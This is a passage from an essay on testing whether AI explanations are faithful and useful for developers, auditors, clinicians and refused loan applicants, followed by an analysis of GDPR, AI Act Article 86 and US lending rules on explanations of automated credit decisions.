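| User | Job of the explanation | Evidence that it does the job |
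|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finding faults in the model | Developers who have it find more planted faults than developers who see only outputs, including faults nobody told them to look for |
| Auditor | Detecting discrimination | It tells models known to discriminate from models known not to, even when the owner has tried to hide the difference |
| Clinician | Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice | A trial of the same advice with and without it, with separate results for right and wrong advice |
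| Refused applicant | Correcting, contesting or reversing the refusal | The model changes its decision when the bank makes the stated change, and people who act on the explanation succeed |

Evidence that an explanation works for one purpose doesn't show that it works for another. A heatmap that helps developers find planted text tags might still make clinicians accept wrong diagnoses. Faithfulness to the model also matters more for some purposes. A clinician might decide better with an explanation that doesn't describe the model, provided it points to something on the scan that the clinician can check. An auditor needs a faithful explanation, because the audit is meant to establish what the model does. The auditor should also choose the cases and the method, so that the model's owner can't pick flattering ones.

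The applicant's test is the easiest to run. Before sending a letter that advises a higher income, the bank can run the model with that income, then again with the changes the applicant may have to make to earn it, such as starting a new job. Running both would help the bank write a better letter. Checking whether people who follow such letters later get their loans takes longer, but the bank already has the records.

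This kind of testing is rare in medicine. None of the kidney studies covered by *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* that used SHAP, LIME or a similar method had fully validated its explanations with clinicians. Most never tested whether the explanations changed a decision or improved a diagnosis. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* likewise found few prospective studies of whether explanations make diagnosis more accurate or reduce errors.

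This record is the best argument against relying on tested explanations. If researchers have had years to run the tests and haven't, a rule that permits tested explanations may in practice permit untested ones along with a promise to test them later. Even a proper trial covers only one model, one explanation method and one group of users, and the developer may replace the model the following month. It would be simpler to drop the explanations and spend the money on validating the models.

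The second complaint also applies to validation, since a new model needs new validation. For clinicians, the two kinds of test largely overlap. Baydili and colleagues already want a study of how doctors work with the system, and adding a group of doctors who see the advice without the explanation would show what the explanation contributes. The first complaint is harder to answer unless hospitals reverse the default and leave the explanation off the clinician's screen until somebody has produced the evidence. The applicant's case is different because leaving the explanation out of a refusal letter may be illegal.

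### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so these rules can apply even when the lender makes the final decision.

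Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court's 2025 ruling in case C-203/22, about the Austrian phone contract, partly answered this. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

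The phrase "actually applied" is the closest EU law comes to requiring that explanations be faithful. If a bank's letter attributes a low score to income when the postcode lowered it, the letter does not describe the principles the bank actually applied and should fail the requirement. But the ruling sets no measure of faithfulness and doesn't oblige the company to test its explanation before sending it. The person has to suspect a problem and complain before an outsider might get to compare the explanation with the model. That comparison is more likely if the company invokes the trade-secret procedure to keep the model private.

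Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a person seriously harmed by a decision can also ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI's output, such as our loan officer's. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right, and only to the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, with some exceptions. The listed systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

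It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same new dates.

| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Applies |
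| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies on paper, but depends on a definition that doesn't |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information from the system's maker that helps its users interpret the output | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems on the annex's list |

The amendment postpones Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86, which covers only those systems. A bank could therefore argue that no system will be legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that credit scoring is already on the list of high-risk uses. The amendment does not settle which of them is right.

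The exemption for existing systems may matter more in the long run. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act will apply to those who make and use it only if its design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but that deadline doesn't apply to private banks. As the Act is worded, a bank that launches its credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

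None of these provisions requires anyone to show that an explanation is faithful. Under the amended Act, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems, can order companies to give it access to those systems and explain them, and can fine companies that reply with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 86 sets no comparable standard for what a bank tells an applicant.

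Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that the law should not currently require explainability, because the prevailing methods can neither guide people's plans nor reveal the actual reasons for a decision. In the published version, they write that the methods are "often" incapable of this, which is easier to defend. The bank's letter can guide an applicant's plans if someone has run the model to check it. Their argument does count against a law that accepts any explanation, since a bank could then comply with one that neither guides the applicant nor reveals the actual reasons.

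American lending law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons. Under the official commentary on the rule, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to publish a test showing that they do.
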